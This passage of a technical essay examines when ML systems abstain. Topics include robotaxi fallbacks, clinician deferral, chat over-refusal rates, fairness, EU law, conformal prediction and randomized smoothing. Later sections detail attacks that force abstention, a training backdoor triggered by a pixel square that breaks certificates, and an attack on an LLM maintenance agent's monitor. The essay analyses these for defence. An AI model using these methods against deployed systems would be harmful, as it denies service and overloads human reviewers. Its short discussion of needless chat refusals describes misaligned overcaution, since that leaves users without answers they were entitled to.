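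The waiting cars also held up people who were not Waymo's customers. At 5:46 pm, the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive that one of its cars was blocking a fire truck heading to an active fire, according to Mass Transit's *CA* (2026). Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had to move themselves. An operator that counts only its own staff and vehicles in c_fallback will therefore underestimate the cost of stopping.

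Waymo responded mainly by having its cars send fewer requests to remote staff. It can now mark a region as being in a blackout, which gives the cars more context for crossing dark signals without help, and a sudden rise in requests now triggers an internal alert. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, instead told Cyprus Mail that the government should make companies keep backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. Sending fewer requests saves time but leaves more decisions to the car, while backup staff would be idle on most days.

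The blackout fix was specific to power cuts. In November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after several robotaxis could not get through flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

### When a clinician is available

A system can abstain much more easily in breast screening than in driving, because radiologists already read the images and a short delay rarely does harm. In the Swedish MASAI trial, whose first results Lång and others published in 2023, a program scored each image for risk. Two radiologists read the highest-risk images and one read the rest, whereas two usually read every image. The trial randomly assigned 80,033 women to one of the two arrangements. With the program, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 without it, and did 44% fewer readings.

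The program never gave a result on its own, so the trial tested a way of allocating radiologists' time. Dvijotham and others (2023) studied deferral more directly with CoDoC, a system that learns when to accept a diagnostic model's result and when to leave the case to a clinician. On UK breast-screening records, it gave 25% fewer false alarms than the usual double reading, with the same rate of missed cancers, and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. But the study used past cases, so it could not measure how clinicians would behave if they saw only the cases that were difficult for the model.

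Whether a refusal pays depends on how well each side does on the inputs that the model would refuse. If the model is right on a share m of them and the clinician on a share h, an error costs L and a review costs k, refusing is worthwhile when

(h − m) · L > k.

With m = 0.6, h = 0.9 and an error 100 times as bad as a review, each refusal saves the equivalent of 29 reviews on average. The case for abstention is strongest here because a competent person is available and the delay does little harm. In emergency triage, k includes the harm to every patient further back in the queue, and h may fall as staff tire, so a refusal that would be worthwhile when the department is quiet can be harmful when it is crowded.

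### Needless refusals in chat systems

A chat system usually refuses because it judges a request to be dangerous, whereas a smoothed classifier abstains because the vote is too close. But a false alarm affects the user in a similar way. Someone who asks an innocent question gets no answer and has to rephrase it, look elsewhere or give up.

Developers can keep such refusals rare. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that filters trained to block jailbreaks raised the refusal rate on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. In January 2026, it reported a rate of 0.05% for a newer version. On a million harmless requests, these rates would mean about 3,800 and 500 needless refusals. Both figures are the company's own, and neither filter offers a certificate.

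When the system refuses here, the person asking is left to find the answer. This places little burden on the company, and that person may be the only one who notices the difficulty it causes. A hospital can count the scans waiting for a radiologist, but a company may never learn whether someone who gave up on a medical question found the answer elsewhere.

### Who gets refused

A low overall abstention rate can hide a high rate for a small group. Suppose a loan system abstains on 5% of applicants from a group that makes up 90% of the total, and on 30% of everyone else. The overall rate is 7.5%, but the smaller group makes up 40% of the review queue. Applicants in that group wait longer if the reviewers are slow, though they may get better decisions if the reviewers are more careful than the model.

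The people who do get an answer can also be worse off. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Jones and others that the option to abstain can harm some demographic groups even as overall accuracy improves. Suppose a model classifies 100 members of a group and gets 70 right. It has low confidence in 50 of the correct answers and high confidence in the remaining 50 answers, of which 20 are right and 30 are wrong. If it abstains on the low-confidence cases, its accuracy on the cases it answers falls from 70% to 40%.

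Smoothing could create such differences on its own. It lowers accuracy more for some classes than for others, and if the votes for those classes are also closer, the system will abstain on them more often.

Lenders and colleagues propose a system that can refuse predictions because they look unfair as well as because they are uncertain. It checks a prediction in three steps:

1. Look for a pattern in past predictions that puts the person's subgroup at a disadvantage. One of their examples is a rule that predicts a low income for 90% of Black people with a master's degree but for only 40% of others with the same degree.
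2. If there is such a pattern, compare the outcomes of similar people inside and outside a favoured reference group.
3. If the difference is too large, treat the prediction as unfair. Refuse it when the model is confident, and reverse it when the model is not.

The reviewer receives the reasons along with the case. Lenders and colleagues report smaller differences between groups in error rates and favourable decisions, measured on the cases the system answered. But the third step sometimes changes a person's result without human review, on the assumption that a prediction which is both unfair and uncertain is probably wrong.

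Rabanser (2025) shows in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* that an operator could also abuse refusals by manipulating a model's uncertainty to deny service while its accuracy stays high. His defence checks whether the model's stated confidence matches its real error rate, and uses cryptographic proof that the operator is running the model it claims to run.

### What the law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, including those for emergency patient triage, to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their life. It allows robustness to be achieved through technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans. Developers must also take measures, where appropriate, against adversarial examples, which the Act describes as inputs designed to cause a model to "make a mistake". The Act does not specify whether a needless refusal counts as a mistake.

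Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to disregard or override its output and halt it in a safe state, and that they be aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. Lenders and colleagues note that the legislation gives little detail on how oversight should take place. It sets no maximum abstention rate or waiting time, so an operator could provide a stop button and a trained reviewer and still have a fallback that fails under load.

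These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already need safety approval. The National Law Review reported both dates that month. Cars fall mostly outside these articles because separate EU vehicle-approval laws cover them.

California's new robotaxi rules give companies 30 seconds to respond to calls from police, firefighters and other emergency officials, according to CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*. A proposed state law would also limit how many vehicles one remote operator can monitor. Moon (2026), in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*, describes a penalty for blocking first responders for more than 30 minutes. Limits like these apply to the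 fallback itself, so a company whose call centre is too small cannot meet them just by making its model more accurate.

### Choosing an action by its cost

A car does not always need to know what a sign says in order to act safely. If missing a stop sign is 99 times as bad as stopping needlessly, the car should stop whenever the chance of a stop sign is above 1%. In general, the threshold is

t = cost of a needless stop / (cost of a needless stop + cost of a missed stop sign).

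A smoothed classifier can use such a rule directly. Let p be the probability that the base classifier returns "stop" under noise, and let the car stop whenever p is above t. Since an attack of size ‖δ‖ can lower Φ⁻¹(p) by at most ‖δ‖/σ, the decision to stop cannot change within

R = σ · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(t)).

The sign with a 55% vote had a certified radius of only 0.03 at σ = 0.25, because a majority vote sets t at one half. With t at 0.01, the decision to stop has a radius of 0.61. The car can therefore act on a vote that was too close to identify the sign reliably.

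The protection is much weaker in the other direction. If the classifier labels 0.1% of the noisy copies of a real speed-limit sign "stop", a majority vote has a radius of 0.77, but the decision to drive on has a radius of only 0.19. A small change to the image could make the car stop needlessly, which may itself be dangerous on a fast road. The threshold must therefore reflect how harmful each kind of error would be in the situation, and the operator again needs labelled images to relate vote shares to real probabilities.

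### A second model

A system can stay fast by handing a doubtful input to another model. To predict the benefit, the operator has to test the second model on the inputs that the first one refuses, because these are often difficult for any model. Suppose the first model answers 88% of inputs and is right on 96% of those. If the second model is right on 80% of all inputs but 60% of the refused ones, overall accuracy is 92%. Using the 80% figure in the formula for u_total would give 94%, which is too high.

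The second model also has to withstand attack, because an attacker who can make the first model abstain then needs to fool only the second. A more robust model may therefore be the better fallback even if it is less accurate. Lorenz and colleagues also mention trying a more precise certifier, which takes more computation but may certify the original answer if that answer is in fact robust.

### Returning several labels

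Instead of refusing, a classifier can return a short list of possible labels. Conformal prediction builds such lists with a guarantee about how often they contain the correct one:

1. Give each label a score that is high when the label fits the image badly, such as 1 minus the network's probability for it.
2. Calculate the score of the correct label on a separate set of labelled images, and find the threshold Q that about 90% of those scores do not exceed.
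3. For a new image, return every label whose score is at most Q.

If the new image comes from the same source as the labelled ones, the list contains the correct label at least 90% of the time. Statisticians call this rate coverage, but it differs from the coverage of a selective classifier.

The guarantee fails under attack. Gendler, Weng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction*, found that on attacked CIFAR-10 images, the lists contained the correct label only about 30% of the time. Their remedy is to average each score over Gaussian noise and apply Φ⁻¹ to the result. An attack of size ε can then raise the score by at most ε/σ, so the system returns every label with

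score ≤ Q + ε/σ.

The higher threshold restores the 90% guarantee against any attack up to size ε, but it makes the lists longer. Suppose σ = 0.25 and Q = 0.5, and the network's average probabilities for a sign under noise are 55% for "stop", 25% for "speed limit", 12% for "give way" and less than 5% for any other label.

| Size of attack covered | Average probability a label needs | Labels returned |
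|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | Stop |
| 0.125 | 16% | Stop, speed limit |
| 0.25 | 7% | Stop, speed limit, give way |

A list is useful when all its labels call for similar action. A car can slow down for both "stop" and "give way", and a doctor may be able to order one test that separates three possible diseases. But a list containing "stop" and "speed limit" doesn't settle what the car should do, and a list of every known sign gives the car no more information than a refusal would. Gendler and colleagues found that the lists were often large when the network had not learned to handle noise.

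The 90% is also an average over images, so a system could meet it while nearly always leaving the correct label off the list for one rare sign. The proof does not fully cover a real system, which can only estimate the noise-averaged scores from a sample. Gendler and colleagues left a bound on that sampling error to future work.

### Refusing only some pixels

A car's vision system often labels every pixel, for instance as road, pavement or pedestrian. Noise will nearly always change at least a few of the million or so labels in an image, so a system that required every label to stay the same would almost never answer.

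Fischer and others proposed in 2021 that the system should vote on each pixel separately and abstain only on the doubtful ones. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, restate the rule. The operator picks a threshold τ of at least one half, and the system labels a pixel only if its top-class probability is above τ. No change to the image smaller than

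R = σ · Φ⁻¹(τ)

can then alter any of the labels it returned. At σ = 0.25, a τ of 0.75 gives a radius of 0.17 and a τ of 0.9 gives 0.32. A higher τ protects the labelled pixels against larger changes but leaves more pixels blank.

Testing so many pixels makes false certificates more likely. If each of a million pixels had a 0.1% chance of a false certificate, an image could contain a thousand of them. A simple correction divides the failure probability by the number of pixels. For τ = 0.75, a pixel given the same label in every noisy copy then needs 73 copies instead of 25. The increase is modest because all the pixels share the same copies.

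Anani and colleagues apply the rule to maps that show which pixels influenced an image classifier's decision. They mark each pixel as important or unimportant, and leave it blank when the mark changes too often under noise. A blank area does little harm, since a person reading the map can ignore it.

For a car, the position of the blank pixels matters more than their number. In an image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, a pedestrian 40 pixels wide and 100 tall covers only 0.4% of the picture, so a system that labels 99.6% of the pixels could leave the whole pedestrian blank. The route-planning software therefore needs a rule for handling blank pixels. It could treat every one as an obstacle, which is cautious but may stop the car whenever a patch of road ahead is unclear.

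## Attacks that force a system to abstain

An attacker who cannot make a system misread a stop sign may still be able to make it abstain. This attack, called forced abstention, does the most harm when the system's fallback is slow, expensive or inaccurate. *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (2026) describes rejection mechanisms as attack surfaces.

In the paper that introduced PREDICT, Cohen and colleagues warned that a change to the input slightly smaller than the certified radius can bring the vote so close to a tie that PREDICT abstains most of the time. The certificate is still correct because the smoothed classifier's answer has not changed, but a sample of practical size is too small to show which class is ahead.

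### Pushing a vote towards a tie

An attack of size ‖δ‖ lowers Φ⁻¹ of the top-class probability by at most ‖δ‖/σ. The probability therefore stays above any chosen level t as long as

‖δ‖₂ < σ · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(t)).

Setting t to one half gives the ordinary certified radius. PREDICT requires a larger majority, such as 67 votes out of 100 or 5,166 out of 10,000. In the stop sign example with two classes, σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.32. With 100 copies, t is 0.67 and the formula gives a distance of 0.21. With 10,000 copies, t is 0.517 and the distance is 0.31.

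Even at these distances, the system may abstain about half the time, because a probability of exactly t yields enough votes in only about half of all samples. For a 99% chance of an answer from 100 copies, the probability has to be about 0.77, which reduces the distance to 0.14. The table shows both distances and the effect of an attacker's worst possible change of size 0.30.

| Noisy copies | Answers at least half the time within | Answers at least 99% of the time within | Abstains after a worst-case change of 0.30 |
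|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 99.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.1% |

A change of 0.32 is just inside the certified radius, which is 0.3204 before rounding. After the worst change of that size, PREDICT would need about seven million noisy copies for an even chance of answering. Processing them would take nearly three hours at the speed Cohen and colleagues reported for ImageNet photographs.

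The attacker must also avoid changing the input too much, since a larger change may give the wrong class a clear lead, and PREDICT will then return that class instead of abstaining. For a linear base classifier and 100 copies, PREDICT mostly abstains if the change is between 0.21 and 0.43. With 10,000 copies, that range shrinks to between 0.31 and 0.33. Extra copies therefore make it much harder to force an abstention, although a change above the range produces a wrong answer, which may be worse.

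In *Randomized Smoothing under Attack* (2022), Maho, Furon and Le Merrer ran query-only attacks against smoothed classifiers to examine this gap between the theorem and sampled votes. They found that the settings that give high certified robustness differ greatly from those that defeat such attacks while preserving accuracy. An operator who tunes a system for certified robustness may therefore choose poor settings for the attacks it will face.

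### Systems that require a certified radius

Forced abstention is much easier when the system answers only if it can certify a radius of at least r. The top-class probability must then be at least Φ(r/σ). Putting that level into the formula as t gives

σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r = R − r,

where R is the certified radius of the unaltered image. An attack smaller than R − r cannot force the system to abstain, apart from sampling error. If the attacker can make changes of up to r, the system is sure to keep answering only where R is at least 2r.

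In the earlier example, the system required a radius of 0.5 and the image had a certified radius of 0.8. An attacker needed a change of at least 1.3 to get a different answer, but a change of 0.3 may be enough to get a refusal. Raising the required radius to 0.6 would increase the first figure to 1.4 and reduce the second to 0.2.

Cohen and colleagues' results show how many correct answers an attacker might remove this way. Each noise level gives a different smoothed classifier, so the results have to be compared within one noise level. Their σ = 0.25 ImageNet classifier certifies nothing at radius 1.0, so if it must certify a radius of 0.5 before answering, it cannot guarantee an answer for any photograph under an attack of size 0.5.

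| Dataset and noise level | Required radius r | Answered correctly, no attack | Sure to be answered correctly under attacks up to r |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, σ = 0.50 | 0.5 | 46% | 37% |
| ImageNet, σ = 1.00 | 0.5 | 38% | 33% |
| ImageNet, σ = 1.00 | 1.0 | 33% | 19% |
| ImageNet, σ = 1.00 | 1.5 | 26% | 12% |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.50 | 0.25 | 55% | 43% |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.50 | 0.5 | 43% | 22% |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.50 | 0.75 | 32% | 8% |

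On CIFAR-10, a required radius of 0.5 leaves about half of the correct answers open to forced abstention, and a radius of 0.75 leaves three-quarters open. The last column is a minimum, since a real network may keep answering under larger attacks.

The same doubling affects Levine and Feizi's patch defence. A 5-pixel patch can change 8 of the 32 votes, so a certificate requires a lead of more than 16. A patch could turn even a unanimous vote of 32 to 0 into 24 to 8, a lead of exactly 16. If the system answers only when it has a certificate, a patch may therefore force it to abstain on any image, unless the tie-breaking rule favours the leading class.

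### Backdoors that remove the certificate

Lorenz and colleagues attacked certified systems during training. They planted a backdoor, a hidden response that the attacker activates by adding a trigger to an input. Backdoors usually make a model return a wrong class, but this one makes the certifier fail, so the system abstains. The model behaves almost normally on images without the trigger, so an operator who tests it on them sees nothing unusual. In the experiments the trigger was a white 4-by-4-pixel square in the top left corner of the image, but on a real road sign it could be a sticker.

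They considered two kinds of attacker:

- An attacker with direct access controls the training itself, such as a supplier who sells a finished sign reader to a carmaker.
- An attacker with indirect access can only add examples to the training data, for instance by planting files in a public malware collection.

The certifiers in this study work out the lowest and highest score that each class could receive anywhere in the perturbation ball. They certify a prediction if the lowest score of the predicted class is above the highest score of every other class. The direct attacker trains the model on its normal task and on robustness, but adds a third loss for images with the trigger:

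max(0, lowest score of the correct class − highest score of its closest rival).

If "stop" can score no lower than 4 and "speed limit" no higher than 3, this loss is 1. Training pushes it down to 0, where the two ranges meet and the certificate fails. The indirect attacker adds randomly labelled images that carry the trigger. The model cannot learn a consistent answer for them, so it ends up giving the labels similar scores on triggered images.

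Lorenz and colleagues tested both attacks on handwritten digits, and the indirect one also on German road signs in 43 classes. The added images amounted to 1% of the original training data. The table gives the share of predictions that the certifier could prove robust when an attacker can change every pixel by up to ε on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. "Provable training" means training the network to do well on the certifier's bounds.

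| Attack | Dataset and training | ε | Without trigger | With trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Digits, provable | 0.04 | 95.6% | 10.5% |
| Direct, keeping labels correct | Digits, provable | 0.05 | 94.1% | 0.0% |
| 1% added images | Digits, ordinary | 0.02 | 86.6% | 15.6% |
| 1% added images | Digits, adversarial | 0.02 | 91.5% | 15.7% |
| 1% added images | Digits, provable | 0.05 | 94.8% | 93.6% |
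| 1% added images | Road signs, adversarial | 0.005 | 56.4% | 17.5% |
| 1% added images | Road signs, provable | 0.005 | 82.2% | 40.8% |

The second row shows the largest effect, a fall of 95 percentage points from an unattacked model's 94.8%. The attacked model still classified 98.6% of the triggered digits correctly, so checking only accuracy would not reveal the attack. Lorenz and colleagues' abstract links the 95-point fall to 1% of poisoned data, but they obtained it with the direct attack. The largest fall they report from adding 1% of images is about 85 points, from 88.3% to 3.5%. This was in a separate experiment, apparently with the same set-up as the third row, where the result was 15.6%, so the effect seems to vary between runs.

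On road signs with provable training, the attack raises the abstention rate from about 18% to 59%. In the fifth row, it hardly affects the certificates, but accuracy on triggered digits averaged 8.8% across the five models with provable training, slightly below the 10% expected from random guessing. At this ε, the models therefore returned mostly certified wrong answers, and the system would have acted on them without calling the fallback.

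Three existing defences did little against the backdoor. Fine-pruning removes neurons that are inactive on clean data and retrains the rest. With 75% of the neurons in one layer removed, the certified share of triggered digits rose from 15.6% to 38.0%, compared with 90.8% for clean digits. Neural Cleanse looks for a small change that sends every image to the same class, and trojan network detection looks for unusually large changes in the scores. Both missed the backdoor because it does not favour any particular class.

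Lorenz and colleagues did not test randomised smoothing, but they think similar backdoors would probably work on it. This is plausible because a base classifier that has learned random labels for triggered images may well split its votes. The noise would not hide the trigger, because a white 4 by 4 square on a black background has an ℓ2 norm of 4, which is 16 times a noise level of 0.25. Lorenz and colleagues also cite Mehra and others, who attacked smoothing by poisoning the training data to shrink the certified radius of one chosen class. A system that requires a fixed radius would then abstain more often on that class.

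### A maintenance agent that hands over nearly everything

*ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) measured forced abstention in an industrial system that monitors engines. A neural network estimates each engine's remaining life from its sensor readings, and a language model decides whether to order maintenance. A separate monitor compares each estimate with the engine's recent history, because an engine's remaining life cannot rise and can fall by at most one operating cycle per cycle. If an estimate breaks this rule by more than a set tolerance, the monitor abstains and sends the decision to a human planner.

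The monitor uses no smoothing. Its developers calibrated the tolerance on whole records of unattacked engines, including engines close to failure, so that the monitor should hand over at most 5% of an unattacked engine's readings on average. On simulated aircraft engines, it handed over 2.7%.

That limit applies only when nobody is attacking. Arunkumar and colleagues altered the sensor readings by no more than a fixed amount to trigger the monitor as strongly as possible. It abstained on 96.1% of queries when it compared each estimate with the previous 30, and on 98.8% when it used only the previous five. They assume a planner spends half an hour on each case at a cost of $45, so under attack, labour alone costs about $43 per decision. Without an attack, the whole system cost $6.90 per decision.

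An operator who sees signs of tampering might make the monitor stricter. This makes it harder for an attacker to get a false estimate past the monitor, but it also lets smaller changes trigger an abstention. Raising the required radius of a smoothed classifier has the same drawback.

The paper states that it does not defend against this attack, but argues that forced abstention is "loud". The attacker gives up secrecy, and the operator learns that something is wrong instead of acting on a false estimate. This is a fair point about an attack that triggers 96% of the time, but the cases already waiting for a planner still need review. Secrecy also matters less to an attacker whose aim is to stop the work.

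### More copies and certified margins

Taking more copies is an effective remedy for a system that only needs to identify the leading class. In the stop sign example, the gap between the certified radius and the distance at which PREDICT still has an even chance of answering falls from 0.11 with 100 copies to 0.01 with 10,000. Taking more copies barely helps a system that requires a radius r, because an attack can reduce the true radius, and more sampling only measures that reduction more precisely.

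An attacker can also waste computation by making the system classify extra copies. Dahiya and colleagues point out that reducing a certified radius can force the victim to run more noisy predictions, and call this a denial-of-service attack. Suppose a system takes 100 noisy copies of each photograph, and another 10,000 if the first vote is too close. At Cohen and colleagues' speeds, and with the 12% abstention rate they measured, it would take about 2 seconds per photograph on average, or about 15 seconds if an attacker made every first vote too close. The operator can cap the number of copies, but then the system abstains again.

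Cohen and colleagues suggested certifying a distance within which the leading class stays ahead by a set margin. The formula at the start of this section does this for two classes. A system could then report two distances for the stop sign, 0.32 for the answer itself and 0.14 for a 99% chance of returning it from 100 copies. In practice, the system would have to replace p_A with a lower bound. The operator would then know where forced abstention becomes possible, but the attack would be no harder to carry out.

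Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing*, certify a margin between average class scores instead of vote counts. They also certify the distance within which a single class's average score stays above a threshold. A system that abstains below that threshold is therefore sure to keep answering within that distance. Their method accounts for how the scores vary between noisy copies, which gives significantly larger certified distances on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet than the average alone.

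The variation matters because it affects how far an attack can change the average score. An average of 0.9 could mean that the network gives 90% of the noisy copies a score of 1 and the rest 0, in which case an attack can move many copies from the first group to the second. If the network instead gives every possible copy exactly 0.9, no attack can change the average, because the altered image's noisy copies come from the same space of images and also score 0.9. Real score distributions lie between these extremes.

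### Limiting and detecting forced abstention

Lorenz and colleagues call for worst-case guarantees on how often an attacker can force a system to abstain. Certified radii already provide a weak guarantee. With the ImageNet classifier at σ = 1.00 and a required radius of 1.0, 19% of photographs are sure to get a correct answer under any attack of size 1.0, so the abstention rate can be at most 81%. The true limit is somewhat lower, since photographs with wrong answers and large radii also keep their answers. A limit this high is little help in planning a review team. Better base classifiers would lower it. A smaller required radius would too, but it would weaken protection against wrong answers.

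This limit assumes that the attacker makes small changes to ordinary photographs. Someone who uploads files to an app store or a photo service can make an ambiguous input from scratch, such as a picture that is half one sign and half another. A backdoor trigger can also be far larger than any certified radius. In these cases the operator needs other controls, such as a cap on the number of reviews each account can cause.

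*Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (2026) studies attackers who insert their own inputs into a stream that a system is learning to classify. It proves that, in a difficult case it constructs, wrong answers and abstentions must total at least a constant times √T after T inputs. Quadrupling the number of inputs only doubles this minimum, so it shrinks as a share of the stream. The paper also proves upper limits, which an operator needs to plan a fallback, but only for learning problems that meet certain conditions.

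Monitoring the abstention rate takes little effort, and the rate on clean inputs gives a baseline. Arunkumar and colleagues propose a statistical test on the rate across a whole fleet, together with a limit on how many cases each machine can hand over, but they evaluated neither. Normal variation between engines makes such a test harder to set up. In their data, the monitor handed over 2.3% of an unattacked engine's readings on average, but at least 7.6% for the tenth of engines with the highest rates.

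An operator who monitors only the fleet-wide abstention rate can also miss a narrow attack. Suppose a fleet of cars reads a million signs a day and abstains on 1% of them. A sticker that makes 200 passing cars abstain raises the daily total from 10,000 to 10,200, which is within about two standard deviations even if abstentions are independent. The attack is obvious in the records for that sign, where every car has abstained. The operator therefore needs to track abstentions by place, customer or type of input as well as in total.

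Once an alarm goes off, the operator has to decide what to do with the inputs waiting for review. Lowering the required radius or approving them unread would clear the queue, but it would also let through the wrong answers that abstention was meant to prevent. An attacker could flood the reviewers for this very purpose. It is safer to block the source of the suspicious inputs and keep the normal rules for everyone else, but this works only if the operator can identify the source.

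### Fallbacks that can handle every input

Lorenz and colleagues conclude that a fallback must be able to handle the system's full load, because an attacker can trigger it consistently. Human review rarely has that capacity. The app store that needed 11 reviewers at a 1% abstention rate would need 1,042 to review all 100,000 files a day, and with that many reviewers it would not need the classifier.

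An automatic backup can limit the damage from forced abstention. With the rule-based backup described earlier, an attacker who makes the system abstain every time reduces accuracy from about 95% to 70% but no lower, provided the backup itself resists attack. The operator can then reserve human reviewers for the cases where a mistake would do the most harm and accept the backup's answer for the rest.

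The backup also needs to be independent of the model it replaces. If the same supplier trained both, or both learned from the same poisoned data, a single trigger might disable both. Hand-written rules and fixed safe actions, such as slowing down at any sign the car cannot read, avoid that risk because they involve no training.
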